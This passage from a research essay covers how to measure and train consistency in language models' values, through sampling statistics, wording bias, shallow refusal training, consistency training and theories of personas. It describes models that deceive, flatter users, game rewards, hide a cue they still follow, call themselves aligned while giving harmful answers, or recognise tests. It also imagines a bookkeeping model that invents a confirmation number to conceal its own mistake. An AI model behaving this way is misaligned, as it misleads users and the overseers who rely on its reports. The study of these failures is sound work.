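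They then had another model, Grok 3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models. Phi-4's estimated probability of responding harmfully to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with one rewording. That was the worst of the 25, so a typical one would change the probability less. But a developer who had tested only the original wording, however many times, would have concluded that the question was safe.

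Their probability for one wording therefore does not predict what will happen after release. They then estimate the risk over many wordings, using 30% of the rewritten requests to predict the worst cases in the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but a random split puts versions of the same request in both groups, which makes the task easier than predicting responses to requests about a new subject.

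Rare failures can come from unusual prompts as well as from unusual samples. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) set the temperature to zero and search over prompts. They start with random prompts, keep those that come closest to causing the failure, vary them, and repeat. Multiplying the shares kept at each stage gives the probability of the failure among the original random prompts. For example, if three stages each keep 10%, the probability is one in 1,000.

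This method needs no access to a model's internals, and Eshra and colleagues applied it to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well as to open models. So far they have measured excessively long and repetitive responses rather than value judgements. Their prompts are also artificial strings of tokens, so the results can be used to compare models but not to predict how often users will see a failure.

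People sometimes misread the probability of a harmful output per query when they apply it to a whole service. If a service answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, it would produce an average of one harmful output a day. The probability of at least one on a given day is 63%, so more than a third of days would pass without any. Angell and colleagues use this example but treat the expected number of harmful outputs as if it were the probability of at least one.

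### Separating an opinion from the form of the question

Taking more samples can't correct for a question whose wording biases every answer in the same direction. Someone who approves of a plan should answer yes to "do you approve?" and no to "do you oppose?", but language models often give the same answer to both. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, studied this in ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, using 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million trials.

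Each dilemma set a moral rule against a course of action with better overall consequences. Huang first had the models rate how acceptable each course was, on several scales and in several wordings. The ratings gave each model a stance $\theta$ on each dilemma, from −1 (firmly for the rule) to 1 (firmly for the better consequences). Huang then asked pairs of questions in which the same choice required a yes in one and a no in the other. The probabilities of choosing the better consequences were modelled as

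$$p_{\pm} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $p_+$ applies when that choice requires a yes and $p_-$ when it requires a no. The number $m$ measures how far the form of the question shifts the answer. The number $s$ measures decisiveness, and a small $s$ means that the model goes from almost always choosing one side to almost always choosing the other over a narrow range of stances. Some invented values show how they interact:

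| Stance $\theta$ | Shift $m$ | Width $s$ | Choice requires a yes | Choice requires a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 98% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 60% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | almost 100% | 99% |

When the stance is 0.1 and the model is decisive, a change in wording that shifts the stance by 0.3 in the opposite direction reverses the model's usual answer. Twenty samples of either wording would look consistent, but the two sets would support opposite conclusions. When the stance is 0.8, the same shift has almost no visible effect. A test of easy dilemmas can therefore make a model look unaffected by wording when it isn't.

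Reversing the question had almost no overall effect on Gemini 3 Flash's answers, but only three dilemmas were close calls for it. According to the fitted formula, two large shifts may have offset each other, one towards the word "no" and the other towards the option printed first. For GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning, 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis were close calls, and the fitted shift from the answer word was still only −0.03. This is much better evidence that the word didn't matter.

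Decisiveness in this sense is distinct from temperature. Huang ran every model at temperature 1, and the fitted $s$ still ranged from 0.03 to 0.95.

Reversing a question also changes several things at once, because "yes" is a word, a position in the list of options and an affirmative verdict. Huang varied these separately. In Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the total effect was −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, of which −0.70 came from favouring the word "no" and −0.21 from favouring the option printed last. In GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning, the total effect was only −0.08, so the model would have passed an ordinary test for this bias. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42, the largest such effect in the study.

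Reasoning reduced only some of these effects. The total for Sonnet 4.5 moved 0.70 closer to zero. In Luna, the preference for affirmative verdicts fell from 0.42 to 0.22 at the highest reasoning setting tested, while the total stayed about the same.

Huang avoided most of the problem by having models state a decision in their own words instead of choosing from listed options. Two other models then classified each decision. Both found a clear choice in 97.5% of 23,035 responses, and they never assigned opposite choices to the same response. The decisions also agreed well with the ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87.

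The formula's conclusions are limited by its assumptions that the form of a question shifts the answers to every dilemma by the same amount, and that "approve" and "oppose" are exact opposites. The ratings could have their own biases, though different rating scales agreed with each other much better than the yes-or-no questions did. Despite the 1.35 million trials, the main results rest on 18 dilemmas, most of which are well known and probably in the models' training data.

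### The case for one sample per prompt

If the aim is to estimate an average over many situations, a fixed budget goes furthest with one sample for each prompt. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of an average score over $n$ prompts with $K$ samples each. If $x$ is a prompt's true average score and $\sigma^2$ is the variance between its samples, the variance is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right) = \frac{K\,\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{B}$$

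where $B = nK$ is the total number of samples. For a given $B$, the right-hand side is smallest when $K = 1$. Suppose that the probability of a given answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts, so that $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is 1/12 and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]$ is 1/6. One sample for each of 1,000 prompts gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Ten samples for each of 100 prompts cost the same and give a standard error of 3.2 points.

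Extra samples are worthwhile for this purpose when no more prompts are available. In Miller's example, a second sample per prompt cuts the variance by a third and four samples cut it by half, but no number of samples can cut it by more than two thirds. Repeats matter more when two models are compared on the same prompts, because the same prompts are often hard for both and that part of the variation largely cancels. Wang found that the remaining noise usually came more from sampling than from the choice of prompts.

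Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise with less compute, because it changes what the test measures. If a model's probability of giving a particular answer is spread evenly between one third and 1 across yes-or-no questions, users will see that answer 67% of the time. At temperature zero, the model gives that answer on every question where its probability is above one half, so the measured rate is 75%.

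The best evidence for breadth comes from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which drew on about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations. The researchers cut off each sampled conversation after a user message and had an unreleased model write a single reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release, then checked the forecasts against what happened.

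Across three releases, the forecasts were mostly within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. Tests built from difficult prompts were worse at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Tests built from real conversations are also harder to recognise. When asked to tell tests from ordinary use, another copy of the model labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests. It labelled only about 5% of real conversations as tests, and a similar share of the simulated ones.

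For GPT-5.4, the method was no better overall than assuming that each problem would stay as common as in the previous model, although it did better in most categories that changed substantially. One forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues also point out that a million conversations will probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance of seeing one would be about 10%.

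A test can cover many prompts and repeat some of them with few extra samples. In the example of models A and B, a tester who had found about 100 failures among 1,000 prompts could sample just those prompts once more. Model A would fail again on about 10 of them and model B on all 100, so 10% more samples would distinguish the two. The tester should also resample a random selection of the prompts that the model passed, because many of model A's future failures will come from such prompts.

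### What should a report on a model's values contain?

A report should give the distribution of answers for each kind of question, not only the most common answer. It should also state how many prompts the testers used, where the prompts came from and how many samples they drew for each one. If the testers found no failures, the report should give the highest failure rate consistent with that result.

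The margin of error must be calculated with each prompt, rather than each answer, as the unit. Miller warns against pooling all the answers as if they were independent, because we learn less about a model's values from ten answers to one question than from one answer to each of ten questions. Related questions shouldn't be treated as independent either. Miller found that allowing for the overlap made the margin two to three times as wide in two widely used tests, one with several questions about each passage and one with the same questions in many languages.

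Evaluators should measure variation between samples separately from variation between wordings. *Brittlebench* (2026), which tests how rewording affects models, took one sample for each version of a question and acknowledges that its estimate of the effect of wording may therefore include some chance variation. Chance variation can be considerable in open-ended work. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), models suggested new uses for plastic bottles, and differences between samples from the same model and prompt accounted for 11 to 34% of the total variance.

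*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes two groups of factors that affect a test's result. Questions, wordings and repeated samples have random effects that shrink as a test includes more of them. Adding questions doesn't reduce the effects of the temperature, the model and the scoring method, so a report should show how the result changes with each of these rather than average over them. The main result should use the settings that users get.

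For models that reason, testers should report both how much reasoning they requested and how much took place. Huang found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its low setting produced no reasoning tokens in 96.5% of calls. If another model scores the answers, testers should have it score some responses more than once, since Larsen's judge model occasionally gave different labels to the same text. Responses that take no clear side should have their own category.

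For the city-centre example, suppose testers wrote 400 questions about restricting cars, each in three wordings, and sampled ten answers to each wording, for 12,000 answers in total. They might report that the model favoured restrictions in 62% of answers, with a margin of error of three points. They might also report that on half of the questions at least 27 of the 30 answers agreed, that replacing "support" with "oppose" moved the average by 12 points, and that 2% of answers took no side. This analysis would still treat each answer separately. To investigate whether the 62% comes from one set of preferences or a mixture of several, the testers would also need responses in which the model makes several connected choices, and they would need to publish each response's choices together as well as the separate averages.

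## Can training make a model's samples agree?

Suppose a developer learns that a model favours restricting cars in 62% of its answers and opposes it in the other 38%. Capping activations can hold a persona in place while the model runs, but changing the underlying split takes training. Ordinary post-training will change it only if the people or models that grade the responses prefer one side. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) treats the common methods as reweighting the responses a model could already give. In a simple version, a response $y$ to prompt $x$ with reward $r(x,y)$ gets the new probability

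$$\tilde P(y \mid x) \propto P(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly the reward counts. If the graders rate a good case for restrictions and a good case against them equally, both get the same multiplier and the split stays at 62/38. If $\beta r$ is lower by 5 for the opposed answers, their share falls from 38% to about 0.4%. It can't reach zero, because the multiplier is always positive. Real training follows this formula only roughly, but grading each response separately does not reward agreement between samples.

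### Refusals a few tokens deep

With harmful requests, graders clearly prefer one answer, and post-training makes that answer far more common. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that it does so mainly by changing how responses begin. The researchers compared the probabilities that Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B gave to the tokens of harmful answers to 330 requests, before and after post-training. The probabilities differed much more over the first few tokens than later on, a pattern the researchers called shallow alignment.

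The pretrained Llama model gave harmful responses to 69% of the requests, but to only 2% when the researchers started its response with "I apologize, but I cannot". It had already learned to continue a refusal, so post-training mainly had to teach it to start one.

Part of the reason is the training loss. When a model trains on an example response, the loss for each token is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gave to the example's token $y$. The gradient of this loss determines how strongly training pushes each token's score $z_j$:

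$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_j} = p_j - \mathbb{1}[j=y]$$

The last term is 1 for the example's token and 0 for every other token, so the push on the example's token has size $1-p_y$. If the model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.02, the push is 0.98, while a later token with a probability of 0.98 gets a push of only 0.02 and changes the model very little.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar result for two standard training methods by assuming that later tokens become almost certain. In the paper's measurements of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, however, the average probability of the next token rose sharply over the first few positions but levelled off at roughly 0.5. A push of 0.5 isn't negligible, though much of it may affect only the wording, since a refusal can continue in many equivalent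 ways.

The choice of examples probably matters too. Qi and colleagues point out that people rarely write a response that starts to help with a crime and then refuses. When a model instead trains on its own samples and nearly always opens with a refusal, training has little chance to correct what follows a bad opening. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that the parameters that affect early tokens receive more of the training signal, because those tokens influence every later prediction.

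### Learning to recover from a bad start

Qi and colleagues then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on responses that begin badly and recover. Each example joined the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$ to a full refusal $r$, and the model learned to produce only the refusal. The training minimised

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi(y' \mid x')\big]$$

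where $\pi$ is the model's probability and $x$ is the harmful request. The second term preserves the model's usual answers $y'$ to harmless requests $x'$. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.2. Half of the time $k$ was zero, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100.

When a response already contained 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the original model produced a harmful response in 57% of cases and the retrained model in 4.5%. If 1% of samples began this way, they would add 0.57 percentage points to the overall failure rate before retraining and 0.045 points after. Quality on ordinary requests fell slightly, with the win rate against an older OpenAI model dropping from 51.8% to 49.5%.

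Later work extends this. Lyu and colleagues place bad passages at random points in a refusal and train on the placement that the current model handles worst. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did.

In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses the request and states a decision before replying. The effect of training is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. Replacing the decision could make the reply safer or less safe, so the decision still works as a forking token, but it now comes after some reasoning. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's activations can show that a response is harmful even deep into the text, especially at the markers that normally open an assistant's turn. The network therefore doesn't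 always use the information it has about harm when choosing the next token.

Recovery training requires someone to decide which openings are bad. On the city-centre question, neither side's opening is a mistake, so this method can't make the samples agree unless the developer first picks a side.

### Agreement across prompts

Consistency training rewards a relation between responses, so it needs no correct answer for each prompt. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many failures show up only when we compare responses, and propose maximising

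$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1 \sim p(\cdot \mid x_1),\; y_2 \sim p(\cdot \mid x_2)}\big[\phi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)\big]$$

where $\phi$ is higher when the two responses fit together. The two prompts could be identical, in which case the objective would reward agreement between samples, but most experiments use different prompts.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) pairs a plain prompt with a version that contains an irrelevant cue, such as a user's preference for a wrong answer. In Bias-Augmented Consistency Training (BCT), the model answers the plain prompt, then learns to give the same response to the version with the cue. In Activation Consistency Training (ACT), it learns to produce similar activations over the end of both prompts. In tests on Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both methods reduced sycophancy about equally, but models trained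 with BCT resisted jailbreaks better.

Neither method aims to make repeated samples of one prompt agree. Suppose a model splits 60/40 on a plain question. If the training responses are sampled at temperature 1, about 60% of them will give the majority answer, and the log loss is lowest when the model reproduces that split. BCT would then make the split the same with and without the cue, but repeated samples of either prompt would still disagree.

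Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, match the rates directly. They sample 128 responses to each version of a question and give response $i$ to the version with the cue the reward

$$r_i = -(p_x - p_{\text{ref}})(T_i - p_x)$$

Here $T_i$ is 1 if the response picks the suggested option and 0 otherwise, $p_x$ is the share of responses that pick it with the cue, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the share that pick it without the cue. If these shares are 40% and 5%, a response that picks the option gets a reward of −0.21 and any other response gets 0.14. The reward doesn't depend on how the model explains its choice.

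Imran and colleagues argue that BCT can teach a model to hide a cue it still follows. For each question, they sampled one response with the cue and one without. When only the response with the cue picked the suggested option, they checked whether it mentioned the cue. BCT made such mentions less common in both models they tested, while rate matching mostly preserved them.

Some of these switches must happen by chance. A model that ignored the cue but picked the option it suggested 20% of the time anyway would appear to switch to that option on 16% of questions. If training removes the switches the cue caused, most of the remaining ones are chance switches, so the model could mention the cue less often without concealing anything. This can't be the whole explanation, because in GPT-OSS-20B, BCT did not reduce the average switch rate for cues outside the training data, and mentions of those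 cues still fell.

Consistency training can also stabilise a persona. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, gave Gemma 3 27B prompts containing biographical facts that led it to speak as the person described. After BCT on 200 examples about one historical figure, the model stopped adopting any of the 44 personas in the test. BCT also nearly eliminated the distressed replies the model gave after users repeatedly rejected its work. Three methods that matched internal states made this distress worse, although they had reduced sycophancy.

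### When agreement settles on a bad answer

Rewarding agreement between samples of one prompt strengthens whichever answer is already more common. If a two-way question gets one answer with probability $p$, two samples agree with probability

$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad \frac{dA}{dp} = 4p-2$$

When a question has two possible answers, rewarding agreement between samples makes the more frequent answer more frequent still, so a 60/40 split moves towards 100/0 regardless of which answer is better. This can lower accuracy. A model that is right in 70% of samples on half of its questions and in 40% on the rest has an accuracy of 55%. If it always gave its majority answer to each question, it would be perfectly consistent, but its accuracy would fall to 50%.

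Rewarding agreement between answers to two different prompts can also make a user's opinion affect conversations in which nobody expressed it. If 60% of answers favour closing the city centre when the user gives no opinion, but only 20% do when the user opposes it, following the gradient of agreement leads the model to oppose the closure on both prompts. Irpan and colleagues avoid this by always using the response to the plain prompt as the target, which works if that response is good.

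Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, trained four kinds of fault into open models, then tested seven consistency methods on them. Reward hacking, in the table below, means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of harmful examples.

| Fault | Runs in which the fault became less common | Average change with ACT | Average change with BCT |
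|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 points | −48.5 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 points | −17.5 points |
| Relying on misleading patterns in data | 50% | +9.5 points | −13.2 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 points | +10.0 points |

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses brittle faults and reinforces stable ones. Their sycophancy results differ from those of Irpan and colleagues, probably because Africa and Mani started with models that were already systematically sycophantic. Sycophancy also rose mainly in models without ordinary post-training. Averaged over the methods that train on a model's own answers, it rose by 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1 but hardly changed in the instruction-tuned versions.

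The evidence only partly supports their explanation. Training a model on its own most likely responses, without selecting for consistency, also tended to reduce reward hacking and emergent misalignment. Much of the improvement may therefore come from retraining on the model's own text. This control did not increase sycophancy, so the increase seen with the full method may come from selecting or revising responses.

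A model can also become consistent by declining to discuss any contested subject. Its samples then agree perfectly, but they are useless to someone who wants advice. Pres and colleagues recommend rewarding helpfulness alongside consistency to prevent this.

### A high score from avoiding one kind of case

*VALCON* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model applies a value the same way when it writes and when it judges. The model receives one of 158 principles, such as physical safety, and writes short exchanges that comply with or violate it. The researchers then clear the context and ask the same model to classify each exchange. The raw score is the share of exchanges for which the model's classification matches the label it was writing for.

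Qwen3-14B had a raw score of 93.5%, but only 9.2% of its cases were meant to be violations. Its balanced score, which weights compliant cases and violations equally, was 67.6%. This implies that it matched the label on about 99% of the compliant cases and 36% of the violations. Qwen3-4B scored 90.2% raw and 50.9% balanced, almost exactly what a model would get if it wrote mostly compliant cases and called every case compliant. In Chinese, GPT-5.1 scored 99.8% on both measures, and 46% of its cases were meant to be violations.

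Wu and colleagues examined 200 mismatches and attributed 82% to the model failing to write the kind of case it was supposed to, and only 15% to a mistaken judgement. A mismatch therefore usually doesn't mean the model holds conflicting values. A model that avoids writing harmful text could lose points even if its judgements are sound. The benchmark also compares two roles, so it doesn't measure how often repeated judgements of the same case would differ.

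One training method adds a penalty when a model's activations differ between cases the model wrote and matching cases from another source. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the method improved accuracy on violations by 5.1 points in Qwen3-0.6B, 18.3 in Qwen3-1.7B and 3.7 in Llama-3-8B. But giving violations more weight in training accounted for almost all of the gain in Qwen3-1.7B, where the penalty added only 0.3 points. The activations sometimes became more alike without a comparable improvement in accuracy, so it is unclear how much the similarity matters.

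### Training can make a persona less stable

Character training is meant to give a model chosen traits. *Open Character Training* (2025) asks a model to choose between pairs of traits under three different instructions. This tests whether the model's preferences stay the same when the instruction is reworded, but not whether repeated samples from the same prompt agree.

*Stable Personas* (2026) measures repeated conversations, though its personas come from prompts instead of training. Models played people with different levels of ADHD symptoms, and differences between runs under identical conditions made up only about 7% of the variance in scores. That share is small partly because the personas differed so much from one another, which raised the total variance.

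The clearest evidence on how training affects repeated answers comes from *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models on insecure code, with secure code as a control. Each model then played 100 personas and, as each persona, answered 30 questions about morality ten times each at temperature 0.1. The researchers define robustness as the inverse of the average standard deviation between repeated answers.

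Robustness fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code, or roughly four times as much spread. But it also fell by 60% after training on secure code, or about two and a half times as much. Most of the loss therefore occurred even when the fine-tuning data was harmless. A developer who trains a model for an unrelated skill could make its answers about values less consistent without noticing.

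Training GPT-4o on insecure code caused large as well as small fluctuations in its ratings. Repeated ratings on a scale from 0 to 5 differed by at least four points for 109 of the 3,000 combinations of persona and question, compared with two after training on secure code and none before either kind of training. This was partly because extreme ratings rose from 19% to 73% of the model's answers, and a switch from one extreme to the other is a large change. The model still answered a simple lookup task perfectly, so it could still follow the answer format.

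Training can also make a model's description of itself differ from its behavior. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets. They had each version answer 350 questions ten times and choose whether a description of an aligned AI or one of a misaligned AI fitted it better.

Versions trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice always chose the aligned description, although they gave at least one harmful answer to 65% (insecure code), 97% (security advice) and 92% (legal advice) of the questions. When the version trained on insecure code was shown one of its own very harmful answers beside an alternative, it picked its own as the more likely answer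 only 14% of the time, compared with 97% for its harmless answers.

The harmfulness figures count the worst of ten answers, so a version with a 10% chance of harm in each answer would still reach 65%. Such a model could call itself aligned, and that would be true of most of its samples. But its self-description would be a poor safety check because it leaves out the harmful ones.

### The value of disagreement

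If training makes every sample give the same wrong answer to a factual question, users can no longer detect the error from conflicting answers or correct it by voting among the samples. Consistency constraints could also make a model too rigid for tasks that need flexibility, as Pres and colleagues acknowledge.

Not all variation is useful diversity, however. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) separates differences between assigned personas from differences between samples of the same persona. Across seven features of language, the persona accounted for about half of the variation in Qwen3-4B and 17% in MiniMax-M2-Her. Most of the variation in MiniMax-M2-Her's language was therefore noise between samples of the same persona, and reducing it need not make the personas more alike.

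For open questions, a developer can also choose what the samples should agree on. A model could learn to always give the arguments for and against closing a city centre, and to explain which facts about the city would favour each side. Its samples would still vary in wording and examples, but users would no longer get opposite advice by chance.

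## Can a model that sometimes does the opposite be said to hold a value?

Suppose a model keeps the accounts of a small company and has sent a payment to the wrong supplier. The owner asks whether all the payments went out correctly. In 95% of samples, the model reports its mistake. In the other 5%, it says that everything went out correctly, invents a confirmation number and maintains the lie when the owner asks follow-up questions. Whether this model values honesty depends on how often a tendency can fail and still count as a value. It also depends on what "this model" refers to, because the same network produced both kinds of answer but each conversation contains only one.

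### What would hold the value?

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that the network itself holds no values. The paper compares a chatbot to an improvising actor who hasn't settled on a character before the scene begins. At any point in a conversation, many characters fit the text so far, each with some probability. The paper calls this distribution a superposition of characters. Each new piece of text makes some of the characters less likely.

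"Role play with large language models" illustrates the idea with the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game thinks of an object and keeps it in mind throughout, but a chatbot told to do the same need not choose one. It can make each answer fit the earlier ones and name a fitting object only when the user gives up. If the user then regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits the earlier answers.

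One finished game wouldn't reveal whether the player chose the object before answering or only at the end. Let $o$ be the object and $a$ the series of answers. A player who chooses first produces a particular game with probability $P(o)\,P(a \mid o)$, and a player who answers first produces it with probability $P(a)\,P(o \mid a)$. These probabilities are equal if both players sample from the same joint distribution. But suppose there are eight equally likely objects, the answers have ruled out six, and the user regenerates the reveal. The first player names the same object each time, while the second names the other remaining object half the time. Similarly, a lie that stays consistent to the end of a conversation doesn't show that the model had decided to lie at the start.

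A network can sometimes carry a plan that isn't in the text. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude had to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its activations represented the word "rabbit" before it began the new line. But under controlled conditions the activations depend only on the text so far, so every sample with the same text starts with the same plan. A hidden plan therefore can't explain why one sample lies to the owner and another, from the same prompt, doesn't. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that a model that reasons in writing can commit itself to its secret object by noting it down, but the commitment lasts only as long as the note stays in the model's input.

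On the superposition view, the network could play an honest bookkeeper or a deceptive one, and random sampling determined which one the owner got. Two conflicting samples therefore don't show a change in values. However, Shanahan and colleagues were mainly describing models before post-training, and post-training can make some characters far more likely than others.

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues is an account of that change. They predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that response to that prompt, and they expect training to make the Assistant more like that character. In the strictest version, training works like Bayes' rule. If an honest character is twice as likely as a deceptive one to write a certain response, training on that response doubles the odds in favour of the honest one. If both are equally likely to write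 it, the odds stay the same. A character that lies only about its own mistakes could therefore keep its 5% through any amount of training on other subjects. Marks and colleagues consider this strict version somewhat too strong for the evidence.

If they are broadly right, the bookkeeper's samples come from a distribution in which an honest Assistant dominates. The remaining 5% could come from a different character, or from the network's uncertainty about one of the Assistant's traits. Marks and colleagues favour the second kind of explanation for some contradictions within a single response. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed in its reasoning, answered that the equation was incorrect, and then corrected itself. They suggest that the network predicts the Assistant will both say no to simple arithmetic questions and be knowledgeable, and combines the two predictions poorly.

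Marks and colleagues also report a preference that appears outside the Assistant's turns. A user's message promised the model a harmless task if a coin landed heads and a harmful one if it landed tails, and broke off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, continuing the user's text, wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants, it tended to choose the result that led to the task it preferred, while the same network before post-training was usually close to even. This fits badly with a strict version of the view that the network is a neutral engine and only its characters have preferences. Marks and colleagues also discuss the possibility that post-training creates a simple mechanism for choosing between personas. Such a mechanism could favour outcomes that none of the personas wants, so even a perfect understanding of the honest Assistant might not explain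 the 5%.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to an entity tied to one conversation. Different computers, and sometimes different models, may process successive messages, so he identifies the entity with a thread, a series of processing steps that each continue the conversation from the one before. He compares this to the television series *Severance*, in which characters have separate selves at work and at home. If two company owners ask the same question, they talk to two entities, one of which may be consistently honest and the other consistently deceptive.

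Regenerating a reply is a harder case for this view. The original and regenerated replies continue the same conversation, so there was only one entity before they diverged. Nothing about that entity determined whether it was the honest bookkeeper or the deceptive one.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that any such entity persists through a conversation. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) quotes his example of ten exchanges that run in ten different data centres, connected only by the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the connections are much richer. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions. When a conversation moves to another computer running the same model, that computer reprocesses the transcript and rebuilds nearly the same activations. The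 number of links shows how something like the "rabbit" plan can last from one token to the next, though it doesn't show that a mind is present.

Beckmann and Butlin add another candidate, the model-persona view, which identifies a mind with the machinery inside a running model that produces one persona's behaviour. All the deceptive samples would then belong to one deceiver, spread over many conversations. This view requires real boundaries between personas, and the evidence for such boundaries is limited. It comes mostly from models that researchers fine-tuned to misbehave and from Lu and colleagues' study of 275 roles in three open models.

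| View | What could hold the value | What it means when two samples conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition (Shanahan and colleagues) | Nothing, although a character can appear to hold it | The samples settled on different characters |
| Persona selection (Marks and colleagues) | The Assistant | The network's distribution over what the Assistant is like has more than one outcome |
| Thread (Chalmers) | The entity in one conversation | Two entities disagree, and each may be consistent |
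| Model-persona (Beckmann and Butlin) | The mechanisms behind a recurring persona | Two minds disagree, and each appears in many conversations |

These views differ on who lied to the owner, but all of them are compatible with the same 95/5 split. An owner deciding whether to use the model has not yet started a conversation, so there is no thread to assess. That decision depends on the probabilities of the possible conversations.

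### How often may a value fail?

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes two standard accounts of desire, and on both, whether a system has a desire depends on what it does or would do. On the dispositional account, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. On the interpretationist account, a system has a desire if attributing that desire makes good sense of its behaviour. The paper's example is a simulated character, run by a language model, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character met every resident of its simulated town, invited them and asked what activities they would like, and little besides the goal connects those conversations.

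Neither account sets a minimum for how often a model must act on a value to count as holding it. The words "tend to" allow for exceptions, so a model that is honest 95% of the time could still have a desire to be honest. But dispositions also include what a system would do in circumstances that haven't arisen. An owner who asks such a model a question in ten separate conversations has about a 60% chance of never hearing the lie, even though the model still has the disposition to tell it.

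Whether a false answer is deceptive also depends on what the model believes. If the model misread the bank statement in its reasoning in the 5% of samples and concluded that the payment was correct, its answer would be false but not deceptive, and would be weak evidence of how much it values honesty. The invented confirmation number is harder to explain as a mistake. Before counting a false answer as deception, testers should read the model's reasoning to see what it concluded about the facts, though Macar and colleagues' experiment with misleading hints shows that written reasoning can leave out things that influenced the outcome.

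A dispositional account also allows for competing desires. A person may want both to be honest and to avoid embarrassment, and usually act on the first desire. We could likewise describe the bookkeeper as having a strong desire to tell the truth and a weak one to hide its mistakes. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also discuss the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's view that a being with only some of the dispositions typical of belief is a borderline believer. If we treat values similarly, some models will be borderline cases, and describing their dispositions will be more informative than insisting on a yes or no answer about whether they hold a value.

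In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. Their main concern is that a small change to a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to see the behaviour as serving one goal. They suggest two possible replies. Each session might produce a separate agent with its own desires, a view close to Chalmers's, or the behaviour might look unstable while serving a stable hidden goal, such as pleasing the user.

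The hidden goal explains differences between prompts better than differences between samples. A model that wants to please might flatter one user and criticise another because they seem to want different things. But the bookkeeper's samples all begin with the same owner and the same question. A wish to please could explain a 95/5 split only if honesty and deception sometimes looked about equally pleasing, or if the sampled reasoning reached different conclusions about what the owner wanted. The separate-agents reply avoids this problem, but if every sample is its own agent, we can learn about the next agent's desires from the last one's only through the distribution that produced them both.

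### People vary too

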